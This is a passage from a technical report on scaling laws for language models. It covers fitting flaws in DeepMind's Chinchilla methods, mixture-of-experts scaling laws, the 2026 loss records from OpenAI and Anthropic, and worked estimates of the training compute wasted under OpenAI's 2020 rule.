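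The researchers compared the methods by fitting each one 9,216 times to simulated noisy data. The largest error in the size exponent was 716 percent for Approach 2, 296 percent for a search over all five constants from a single random start, 44 percent for DeepMind's version of Approach 3, and 34 percent for the new method. This test was hard for Approach 2 because the formula was very asymmetric, the ranges drifted, and the noise was at or above the top of the range the team used to represent real experiments. But even with a symmetric formula, perfectly placed runs and realistic noise, the estimates from Approach 2 had about eight times the variance of the others.

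Most of the benefit thus comes from fitting the full formula with many starting points, which DeepMind had already recommended. The new method makes this more convenient, but it minimizes the squared error of the loss, while DeepMind's procedure uses the logarithm of the loss and gives outliers less weight. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that the shortcut does not apply directly to DeepMind's version, which in their informal experience extrapolates better.

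### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even a perfect search returns only one set of constants, and others may match the runs just as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much the forecasts from such fits can differ. They used four collections of 81 to 149 training runs each: the reconstructed Chinchilla and Llama 3 data, a set from Apple, and Delphi, an open set from the Marin project. For each collection, they fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for the constants that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training budget while matching the runs at least as well as that fit.

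These fits gave different estimates of how much compute a lab would need to reach a given loss. The highest estimate was 14 times the lowest for one collection and 146 times the lowest for another, with the other two collections in between. The search for extreme fits was not exhaustive, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

The main reason is the trade-off that also affected DeepMind's fit. A lower E can offset penalties that shrink more slowly, so the tested runs do not show where the loss will level off. The curves separate beyond the data, and even a small gap in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. With the published Chinchilla exponents, a lab needs about twice as much compute to lower the part of the loss above E by 10 percent, and about 90 times as much to halve it.

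Some of the spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had not reached the lowest possible fitting loss, so many other fits could do as well or better. Starting the search from more points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125. How far the factors of 14 and 146 would shrink with perfect fits is unknown.

An artificial example shows that better optimization cannot always remove the problem. The researchers generated ten data points, with 2 percent noise, from a curve whose slope changes partway, then fitted a simpler formula with three constants. Two fits came within 1 percent of the best possible match, yet their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 75. The researchers chose the curve to produce this ambiguity, so the example shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

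The forecasts predict the loss at a given budget when the ratio is held at 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla rule is about how to divide the budget. Two fits can give very different losses and still imply similar splits.

### Bounds with a guarantee

Mlodozeniec and Frei replaced the usual search with one that can prove how good its answer is. They first rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss of every training run. They then divide the possible values into boxes, each covering a range for every constant. The lowest and highest corners of a box give the lowest and highest possible predictions for any fit inside it.

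If a measured loss lies outside that interval, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the interval. Adding up these unavoidable errors gives a minimum fitting loss for the whole box. If that minimum is higher than the fitting loss of the best fit found so far, the program discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half. It stops when no remaining box could contain a noticeably better fit.

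A lab can use this to check whether an ordinary fit has reached the minimum. Such a check would have shown, without any outside data, that DeepMind's fit had stopped early. A lab can also use it to calculate a guaranteed range for a forecast, covering every fit within a chosen distance of the best one. For the formula with three constants, each end of the range took less than a minute to compute.

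For the full Chinchilla formula, the researchers could certify the best fit, but certifying a range of forecasts at the precision they needed would have taken too much computation. The factors of 14 and 146 therefore come from an ordinary search. The guarantee also covers only the given runs and formula. It does not account for how the data would change if the training runs were repeated with different random seeds.

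### Runs at a fixed ratio, and other formulas

A scaling law fitted only to runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters can be wrong about which ratio is best. Many labs have trained their test models at 20 tokens per parameter because the Chinchilla rule recommends it, so the number of tokens rises in proportion to model size. If α and β are also close, the size penalty and the data penalty shrink at nearly the same rate, and the fit can determine their sum but not how much each contributes. It may still predict other runs at 20 tokens per parameter quite well.

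Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, derived a test of experimental designs that a lab can apply before training any models. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed. Chinchilla's passed easily, with tokens-per-parameter ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the failures were mild, and Kricheli and colleagues describe those designs as leaving the split weakly determined, not as useless. In 97.3 percent of comparisons in their own experiments, fits to runs that varied model size and amount of text more freely predicted new models better than fits to runs at a dozen fixed ratios. The models had only 5 to 77 million parameters, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to larger ones.

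Other researchers doubt the formula itself. It assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In *Skaling*, researchers at Meta tested this on two large sets of runs and found that increasing both together helps more than the formula allows. They added one constant, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, the new formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45, and the average prediction error typically fell by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the extra constant brought little improvement. The two formulas can recommend very different ratios of training tokens to parameters. On a public set of 404 runs called Farseer, their recommendations differed about tenfold at only ten times the largest tested compute budget. The best ratio fell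 with compute on the Farseer runs, but the fit to Meta's own runs implied that it would rise, so the new formula does not provide a replacement for the 20 to 1 rule.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* goes further and recommends abandoning the two-variable formula, which it describes as lacking a strong theoretical basis. It proposes training a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D, then using those predictions to find the best split. Such a network fits measured runs more closely, but without a built-in equation, there is little to constrain its predictions far outside the data, where labs need them most.

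Readers often cannot tell which of these problems affect a published law. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 23 of the 51 papers left out the fitting method and 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Most papers that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50 per law, and only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

### How far the agreement extends

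Despite these faults, estimates of the size exponent for language models remain close to one half. The table lists results for standard text models, including several Czech and colleagues compiled from other papers. The last two rows follow from the exponents Meta fitted with the extra constant.

| Training runs | Method | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | Approach 2 | 0.49 |
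| Chinchilla, Epoch AI's reconstruction | Approach 3 | 0.51 |
| Chinchilla, runs below 10^21 FLOPs | Approach 3 variants | 0.56–0.57 |
| Llama 3 | Approach 2 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek, three text collections | Approach 2 | 0.45–0.58 |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Approach 3 | 0.46 |
| Farseer | Formula with k | 0.55 |
| Meta's own runs | Formula with k | 0.46 |

These exponents are all well below OpenAI's 0.73. They come from different companies, data and fitting methods, so a shared mistake is unlikely to explain them. For ordinary text models, it is well established that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly equal rates at the budgets these teams tested, up to about 10^22 FLOPs.

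The remaining spread in exponents matters for long extrapolations. Meta's final compute budget for Llama 3 was 3,800 times its largest test budget. Extrapolated that far from the same starting model, exponents of 0.45 and 0.58 give model sizes that differ by a factor of 2.9 and tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of more than 8. Refitting the small runs can't settle which exponent is right, so a lab has to train some larger models to find out. The Marin project did this for Delphi, holding back seven runs of up to 10^23 FLOPs to check forecasts made from budgets up to 300 times smaller.

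## Other scaling findings revised by outside teams

In February 2022, a month before the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind published a scaling law for another type of language model, the mixture of experts, and concluded that the advantage of these models shrinks as they grow. DeepMind had trained every model on the same number of tokens, as OpenAI had in 2020. In 2024, researchers in Warsaw varied that number and reached the opposite conclusion. Outsiders have also interpreted the trend in a loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026, but so far they have not found an error in it.

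### DeepMind's law for mixture-of-experts models

The models in the earlier sections are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative versions of some layers, called experts, and a small component called the router picks which expert processes each token. Such a model can have many more parameters than a dense one without needing much more compute per token. Its size can be measured by its total parameters or by the number it uses for each token, called active parameters.

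Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models to measure how loss depends on the number of active parameters and the number of experts. They tested three routing methods at six sizes, from 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters, with 2 to 512 experts, and trained a dense model of each size for comparison. The largest model had about 200 billion total parameters.

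With n for the active parameters and m for the number of experts, the core of their law is

log L = d + a × log n + b × log m + c × log n × log m

The full version also limits the gain from very large numbers of experts. The last term makes the benefit of experts depend on model size. The slope of log L against log m is b + c × log n. For the best routing method, b was -0.108 and c was 0.009, so the slope is negative for small models and moves towards zero as models grow. In separate fits for each size, doubling the number of experts lowered the loss by about 2.4 percent at 15 million active parameters and 1.3 percent at 1.3 billion.

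Extra experts stop helping when the slope reaches zero, at log n = -b/c. Clark and colleagues calculated this cutoff as 937 billion active parameters for the best method and 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two. The largest models in the experiment had 1.3 billion, so these cutoffs are extrapolations to models about 64 to 720 times larger.

The cutoffs are also very sensitive to the fitted constants. Clark and colleagues warned that an error in the second decimal place of b moves them by orders of magnitude. A change of only 0.01 would lower the cutoff from 85 billion to 9 billion. They thought a cutoff that low was unlikely, because they had trained one larger model, with about 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts, and it clearly beat a dense model of the same size.

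DeepMind presented the law as a reason to adopt mixture-of-experts models, since with the best routing method the benefit would last beyond 900 billion active parameters. With the other two methods, the benefit would end below the size of dense models that already existed, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Other researchers concluded from the law that dense models might eventually outperform mixture-of-experts models.

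### The fixed number of training tokens

The study trained every model for 250,000 updates of 524,288 tokens each, or about 130 billion tokens in total. OpenAI's 2020 runs had the same length and batch size. The smallest models got about 8,700 tokens per active parameter, and the largest got 100. A model at the 937-billion-parameter cutoff would get 0.14. Under the Chinchilla rule, a dense model of that size would need nearly 19 trillion tokens, so a lab would have little reason to train one on only 130 billion.

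Clark and colleagues wrote that their values held only at 130 billion tokens and that they expected the cutoffs to rise with more training. When they trained some of their smallest models on four times as much text, the loss fell by 0.05 for the dense version and by 0.07 for the version with 512 experts. This small test covered only one model size and one routing method, but it suggests that mixture-of-experts models gain more from longer training than dense models do.

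The Chinchilla paper raised the same issue a month later, noting that the fixed token count might have led the mixture-of-experts study to underestimate the benefit of experts. This was largely self-criticism, because 19 of the 22 Chinchilla authors had also worked on that study.

For dense models, Clark and colleagues found that loss falls with size as N^-0.078, and they were reassured that this was close to OpenAI's exponent of 0.076. But both labs had trained every model on 131 billion tokens, so this check could not show whether the result would hold at other training lengths. A more useful check tested OpenAI's formula for loss in terms of model size and number of updates. The formula implied that one of its exponents should stay constant during training, but in DeepMind's runs it changed steadily. The researchers did not claim to have disproved the formula, since the training setups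 differed, but they stopped relying on it for their own models.

### The refit from Warsaw

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied training length and expert size, both of which DeepMind had kept fixed. Most of the team worked at the University of Warsaw and IDEAS NCBR, a Polish research institute. The team trained over 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 billion to 130 billion tokens.

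An expert is usually the same size as the layer it replaces. Krajewski and colleagues split each expert into smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them, which kept the number of active parameters the same. They call the number of pieces per expert the granularity. With a granularity of 16, a layer with 64 standard experts has 1,024 small ones, and each token uses 16 of them. The router can then choose a combination that suits the token better.

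They added granularity, here written s, to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + (A + g/s^γ)/N^α + B/D^β

N is the total number of parameters outside the embeddings. The fit gave E = 0.47, A = 18.1, g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, α = 0.115, B = 30.8 and β = 0.147. Granularity affects only the size penalty. Raising it from 1 to 16 lowers that penalty by about 8 percent, and even an unlimited increase could lower it by only about 10 percent. Smaller experts also increase the router's computation. In one timed comparison, a granularity of 8 reached a given loss faster than a granularity of 16.

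The team fitted a separate Chinchilla formula to dense models and compared them with mixture-of-experts models, each at its best settings. A mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOPs should match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Above 10^25 FLOPs, the dense model should need more than 40 times as much. DeepMind had predicted that the mixture-of-experts advantage would shrink and eventually disappear, but in this fit it keeps growing.

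The best split between model size and training text was similar to the one for dense models. The first three columns below are from the paper, and the last is derived from them.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Active parameters | Best number of tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.95 × 10^18 | 100 million | 4.4 billion | 44 |
| 1.93 × 10^20 | 1 billion | 29 billion | 29 |
| 6.46 × 10^21 | 7 billion | 138 billion | 20 |
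| 4.16 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 941 billion | 13 |
| 4.97 × 10^25 | 1 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 8 |

Active size grows as C^0.55 from the first row to the last, an exponent within the range that other teams have found for dense models.

### How strong the new result is

The forecast for large budgets extrapolates far beyond the data. The team's models had only about 3 million to 86 million active parameters, according to its formula for counting them. The largest could have used at most about 7 × 10^19 FLOPs, so a forecast for 10^25 FLOPs assumes more than 100,000 times as much compute. DeepMind's models were much larger in both active and total parameters.

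The trade-off between E and the two penalties, described in the previous section, is also a concern here. E is 0.47, compared with 1.82 in Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data, and both exponents are less than half as large. Different text and tokenizers may explain part of this, but the runs probably do not determine the constants well enough to give a reliable figure at 10^25 FLOPs. But when the team held back the best-performing 20 percent of its models and predicted their losses from the rest, the typical error rose only from 0.015 to 0.019, which supports the formula near the tested range.

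Krajewski and colleagues attribute DeepMind's result to the fixed token count. They argue that if models grow while training length stays the same, both mixture-of-experts and dense models end up badly under-trained, and at some size the dense model does better. Their published constants do not produce such a crossover. At 130 billion tokens and standard expert size, their formulas predict a lower loss for the mixture-of-experts model than for a dense model with the same number of active parameters, with the gap narrowing from 0.40 at 10 million active parameters to 0.31 at 1 billion and 0.27 at 1 trillion.

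The gap is about 11 percent of the dense model's loss at both 10 million and 1 billion active parameters. DeepMind's slopes for the best routing method imply that 64 experts lowered the loss by 13.5 percent at 15 million parameters and by 7.6 percent at 1.3 billion. The refit therefore does not reproduce the decline that DeepMind measured. The two teams also used different routers, and DeepMind added experts only to every second layer, so the token count may not be the only cause of the difference. Settling this would require rerunning DeepMind's experiment with its original router and several training lengths at each model size.

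The evidence that the cutoffs were wrong is still good. DeepMind had already measured a larger benefit from longer training, and its cutoffs depended on a token count that nobody would choose for such large models. These runs provide weaker support for the claim that mixture-of-experts models are more efficient at every budget.

### Later laws for mixture-of-experts models

Researchers have since treated the number of tokens as a necessary variable. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares its own law with five others, and of the six, only Clark and colleagues' law omits the number of tokens. The newer laws differ in what else they include, such as granularity or separate terms for total and active parameters.

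*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also cites some evidence from larger models. According to its summary, a 2025 study led by Krajewski extended small experts to models with more than 50 billion parameters and found that they can match or beat dense models with the same active compute or less. The 2026 paper itself recommends increasing training text and active parameters together, which it describes as consistent with current practice. It also finds that adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants and leaves its exponents unchanged. If that is right, experts give a roughly steady advantage, which neither vanishes, as DeepMind predicted, nor grows as quickly as the Warsaw team predicted.

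DeepMind's advice on the number of experts has held up better. Clark and colleagues recommended 64 or 128 experts and expected diminishing returns beyond that. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites another 2022 study that found diminishing returns above 256. Krajewski and colleagues even followed DeepMind's recommendation when they fixed the total size of their expert layers at 64 times the standard layer.

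### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. The figures describe the models after pretraining, when they learn to predict text, and before the training that turns them into assistants. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use this loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

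OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. A summary of OpenAI's post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token.

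Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the record with their colleague Tom Cunningham at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the second rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, more than the roughly 0.07 it fell over the preceding three years or so.

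Under a scaling law with fixed constants, a lab that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year would normally see a smaller drop in loss each year, because the part of the loss above E shrinks by a constant percentage. If progress suddenly accelerates instead, then compute grew faster than before, OpenAI improved its methods or data, or the measurement changed.

### Competing explanations for the break

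In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggested the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. In this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw did not claim to be certain of this explanation, but criticized METR for leaving it out.

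The record fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. METR's slow first line thus combines a drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with a long period of little change. If that period was an interruption, the average since GPT-4 is a fairer guide to the underlying pace. The loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026, or about 0.04 a year, roughly twice METR's earlier rate. This average shows that a factor of seven is a poor measure of how much OpenAI's research has sped up, but it doesn't show that the recent pace will slow again.

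The measurement could also explain part of the pattern. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected this, and that OpenAI had acknowledged its test set was small. Mowshowitz doubted that the curve was an artifact but thought it possible.

OpenAI also switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. A larger vocabulary usually divides text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If a new tokenizer produces 10 percent fewer tokens and the model predicts the text as a whole equally well, the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01, an increase larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An uncorrected switch could have hidden real progress in 2024, but it would not explain a sharp drop that began in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

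METR has continued to look for an explanation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of AI capability show no matching break. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, for example when working through a problem at length. They presented this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

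OpenAI pointed out the acceleration itself and METR quantified it, so none of this corrects an error by OpenAI. Epoch AI could test DeepMind's fit because the Chinchilla figure showed the size, compute and loss of each run. OpenAI's chart shows only a date and a loss for each model, which is too little to fit or check a scaling law. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the data but wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show whether the recent models used more compute or got a lower loss from the same amount.

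### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, described this as responding in kind and offered to work with other companies on shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but noted that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

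The levels of the two curves are not comparable. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), each company measured its models on its own code. Some code is more repetitive and easier to predict, so the company with the lower loss does not necessarily have the better model. The companies' tokenizers may also divide code differently, which changes the loss per token even on the same text.

Slopes are easier to compare, and oaoage reports that they are the only part of the two curves that can be compared. A constant difference in difficulty between the two test sets would move a whole curve up or down without changing its slope. But the test can still affect the slope. A tokenizer that splits the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens makes every annual drop look 11 percent larger, and loss can fall faster on one kind of code than on another. These effects probably can't account for a difference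 as large as METR's factor of seven, but they could account for all of a small difference between the companies.

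## How long the errors lasted and what they cost

OpenAI's 2020 rule stood for 26 months before DeepMind published a better one, and the errors in DeepMind's paper went uncorrected for 25 to 48 months. The 2020 rule wasted by far the most compute. Five of the largest language models from that period wasted 39 to 66 percent of their training compute, according to Epoch AI's refitted law.

### Dates of publication and correction

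| Error | Published | Corrected | Duration | Corrected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 rule | January 2020 | March 2022 | 26 months | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| DeepMind's explanation of the 2020 error | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 months | Pearce and Song; Porian and colleagues |
| The Approach 3 constants | March 2022 | April 2024 | 25 months | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| The parameter counts | March 2022 | September 2025 | 42 months | Schaeffer and colleagues |
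| The parabola bias in Approach 2 | March 2022 | March 2026 | 48 months | Czech and colleagues |

Each duration runs from the paper that introduced the error to the first paper that corrected it, though some people knew sooner. DeepMind must have known before March 2022 that the 2020 rule was wrong, because it had already trained Chinchilla by then. The rule did no harm until a lab used it to train a large model, and OpenAI introduced GPT-3 four months after publishing the rule.

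The two errors that lasted longest did little damage. The parameter counts, which may not have been wrong, change the best ratio of tokens to parameters by about 8 percent, and an error that size wastes less than 0.1 percent of a training budget. The parabola bias is usually small for text models, although Czech and colleagues estimated that Approach 2 wasted 6.5 percent of the budget for the largest Llama 3 model. DeepMind's mistaken explanation did not affect the recommended model size, but it led researchers to do extra test runs. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, this took about twice the compute. Bigger errors are easier to notice, which may be why the least harmful ones lasted longest, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern.

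### Delays in adopting the corrections

Some oversized models were already in training when the correction appeared, and a lab cannot easily resize a model partway through. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and about 1.44 training tokens per parameter. Ho and colleagues think Google probably trained PaLM before researchers had developed the new scaling laws, and that OpenAI is unlikely to have trained GPT-4 without the improved understanding.

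Pearce and Song say that developers began training smaller models on more data after the Chinchilla paper. Google described its own refit in the PaLM 2 report of May 2023, 14 months after the correction, but may have changed its practice well before then. For many other models, nobody outside the lab knows which rule the developers used. The error went uncorrected in print for 26 months, but there is no reliable date for when developers stopped following it.

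The Approach 3 constants remained in use long after their correction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calculates the benefit of Chinchilla scaling from DeepMind's printed values of 1.69, 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28. A revised version cites work from September 2026, 29 months after Epoch AI published better constants, and still uses the old ones. The researchers knew of Epoch AI's refit, because another appendix quotes its estimate of E. Using the old constants more than doubles one of their results, as the last part of this section shows.

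Approach 2 has also kept its users. The list that Czech and colleagues compiled includes a study from Meta dated 2026.

### The wasted compute in GPT-3

GPT-3 is the best model to work through in full because OpenAI said that it had followed its own scaling analysis. The calculation uses Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs. The two penalties are

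482.01/(1.75 × 10^11)^0.3478 = 0.0593 for size

2085.43/(3 × 10^11)^0.3658 = 0.1321 for data

Together they come to 0.1913, which gives a predicted loss of 2.009. Nearly 70 percent of the avoidable loss comes from too little text.

The next step is to find the cheapest run with the same loss. At the best split, α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty, so the size penalty makes up β/(α+β), or 51.3 percent, of the total. Dividing 0.1913 in that proportion gives a size penalty of 0.0981 and a data penalty of 0.0933. Each penalty then determines one of the two quantities:

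N = (482.01/0.0981)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 41 billion parameters

D = (2085.43/0.0933)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 777 billion tokens

This run takes 1.92 × 10^23 FLOPs. OpenAI used 3.15 × 10^23, so it wasted 1.23 × 10^23, or 39 percent.

OpenAI could instead have used the whole budget on the best split, 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens. The predicted loss would have been 1.992, an improvement of less than 0.02. Researchers could mistake a gap that small for the effect of some other setting.

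### The other large models

The table applies the same calculation to the five models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed and to PaLM. PaLM's token count comes from the ratio that Ho and colleagues give. The last column shows how much each lab would have wasted if it had used the same budget to train a model of exactly the size the 2020 rule recommended.

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Best split for that compute | Cheapest model with the same loss | Wasted compute | Waste under the exact 2020 rule |
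|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 1.4 × 10^23 | 35 billion parameters, 0.66 trillion tokens | 25 billion parameters | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 53 billion, 0.99 trillion | 41 billion | 39% | 65% |
| Jurassic-1 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 53 billion, 1.0 trillion | 41 billion | 40% | 66% |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 67 billion, 1.2 trillion | 47 billion | 50% | 69% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10^23 | 89 billion, 1.6 trillion | 51 billion | 66% | 73% |
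| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 154 billion, 2.7 trillion | 116 billion | 42% | 80% |

The first five runs used 2.1 × 10^24 FLOPs in total and wasted 1.1 × 10^24 of them, or 53 percent. The wasted compute was almost twice what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

Every lab wasted less compute than it would have by following the rule exactly. The exact rule would have given GPT-3 about 310 billion parameters and only 170 billion training tokens, wasting 65 percent of its compute. OpenAI avoided part of that waste by using 300 billion tokens. PaLM has the largest gap between the last two columns because Google trained it on far more text than the rule prescribed.

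The waste depends mainly on how far a model is from its best size. Near the bottom of the valley, the loss curve is close to a parabola in the logarithm of model size, which leads to a simple approximation:

wasted share ≈ 1 − exp(−(α+β) × x²/2)

Here x is the natural logarithm of the actual size divided by the best size. GPT-3 is 3.3 times its best size, so x is 1.19 and the approximation gives 40 percent, against 39 percent from the full calculation. Because the penalty grows with the square of x, large misses waste far more compute than small ones. In the full calculation, a model wastes 16 percent of its compute at twice its best size, 49 percent at four times, and 76 percent at eight times. Models too small by the same factors waste almost the same amounts, because the two exponents in the refit are nearly equal.

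### Why the 2020 formula hid the waste

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI included a formula for the extra compute that a model of the wrong size needs. According to the formula, GPT-3's waste was about 12 percent, because the model was too small. An OpenAI researcher who checked GPT-3 this way would have concluded that the next model should have even more parameters for its compute budget.

The same formula ruled out the better answer for GPT-3's budget, which is 53 billion parameters according to the refitted law. Under the formula, a model of a given size approaches a minimum loss as training continues, and the best run stops about 10 percent above its own minimum. A model with less than about 29 percent of the size the formula recommends has a minimum above that stopping point, so such a model could never match the best run's loss, however long it trained. For GPT-3's budget, that cutoff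 is about 90 billion parameters.

The rule did little harm at small budgets. At about 9 × 10^19 FLOPs, it and the refitted law both recommend a model of roughly 0.8 billion parameters. At 10^21 FLOPs, the budget of DeepMind's small comparison of the two rules, a lab that followed the 2020 rule exactly would have wasted 9 percent of its compute. At 10^22 it would have wasted 31 percent, and at 10^23 about 55 percent. Labs were increasing their budgets quickly, so they stood to waste a larger share on each new generation of models.

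### The rule at the scale of Llama 3

Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3. If a lab had started from GPT-3 and increased the size with an exponent of 0.73, the size would have grown by a factor of 33:

N = 175 billion × 120.6^0.73 ≈ 5.8 trillion parameters

D = 3.8 × 10^25/(6 × 5.8 trillion) ≈ 1.1 trillion tokens

The refitted law gives an optimum of about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The model would have been more than nine times too large, with less than one token for every five parameters. Under the refitted law, its limited size adds 0.0175 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.0823. The most efficient run with the same loss needs only 7.4 × 10^24 FLOPs, so the lab would have wasted 81 percent of its compute.

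If H100 chips rent for $2 an hour and run at half their peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, the whole run would cost roughly $43 million, with about $34 million of that wasted. This counts only chip rental for the final training run, not staff, failed runs or earlier test runs.

A lab that took the 2020 formula literally, instead of extending it from GPT-3, would have used this budget to train a model with 10 trillion parameters on 0.6 trillion tokens, and the waste would have risen to 92 percent.

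Probably no lab would have gone this far without checking. The budget is about 44 times the level by which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail. A model with 5.8 trillion parameters would also have been very expensive to run, giving the lab another reason to try smaller ones.

### The faulty Approach 3 constants

DeepMind's third method had the opposite bias, towards models that were too small. For Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs, its unrounded constants give an optimal size of 41 billion parameters, compared with 73 billion under the refitted law. By that law, the smaller model has a size penalty of 0.0984 and a data penalty of 0.0617. A run that split its compute optimally between model size and data would reach the same total penalty with 11 percent less compute.

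A reader who used the rounded constants printed in the paper would have chosen a model with 32 billion parameters and wasted 21 percent of the budget. The rounding alone nearly doubles the waste. Both biases grow with the budget, but much more slowly than the 2020 rule's bias does.

| Training budget (FLOPs) | 2020 rule, extended from GPT-3 | Approach 3 before rounding | Approach 3 as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
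| 5.88 × 10^23 | 46% | 11% | 21% |
| 10^25 | 72% | 18% | 29% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 81% | 21% | 32% |

The waste in the first row is hypothetical even for DeepMind, which avoided it by giving Chinchilla 70 billion parameters. An outside team that wanted a formula for loss was at greater risk because only Approach 3 provided one.

### Why models that were too small did less harm

The Approach 3 constants pushed labs in the same direction as the deliberate overtraining that Czech and colleagues describe for small and medium-sized models, so part of the apparent waste was useful because it produced models that cost less to run.

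The compute saved by running a smaller model can offset all the extra compute used to train it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The model with 41 billion parameters, trained with the full Chinchilla budget, uses 6.7 × 10^22 more training FLOPs than the model that reaches the same loss with the least training compute. The second model has 69 billion parameters, so it needs 2 × (69 − 41) billion, or about 56 billion, more operations per token. The smaller model therefore makes up for its extra training compute after about 1.2 trillion tokens of use, or 1.2 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, which a popular product can reach. With the printed constants, the break-even point is about 1.9 trillion tokens.

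Oversized models have no such compensation. The model that reaches GPT-3's loss with the least training compute has 41 billion parameters, so GPT-3 takes 4.3 times as much compute per token to run. After about 460 billion tokens of use, the extra compute used to run GPT-3 exceeds the compute that OpenAI wasted in training it. For a widely used model, the training figures in the tables above understate how much compute the 2020 rule wasted.

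A lab that overtrains its models could still lose money by starting from the wrong estimate of the optimal size. Suppose it always builds models half the compute-optimal size that its scaling law predicts. At Chinchilla's budget, the refitted law would lead it to a model of about 36 billion parameters and add 16 percent to the training cost. DeepMind's unrounded constants would lead it to 20 billion parameters and add 43 percent, which the lab would recover only if the model were used very heavily. The bias also matters for the largest models, which labs still often train close to the optimum, according to Czech and colleagues.

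### Limits of the estimates

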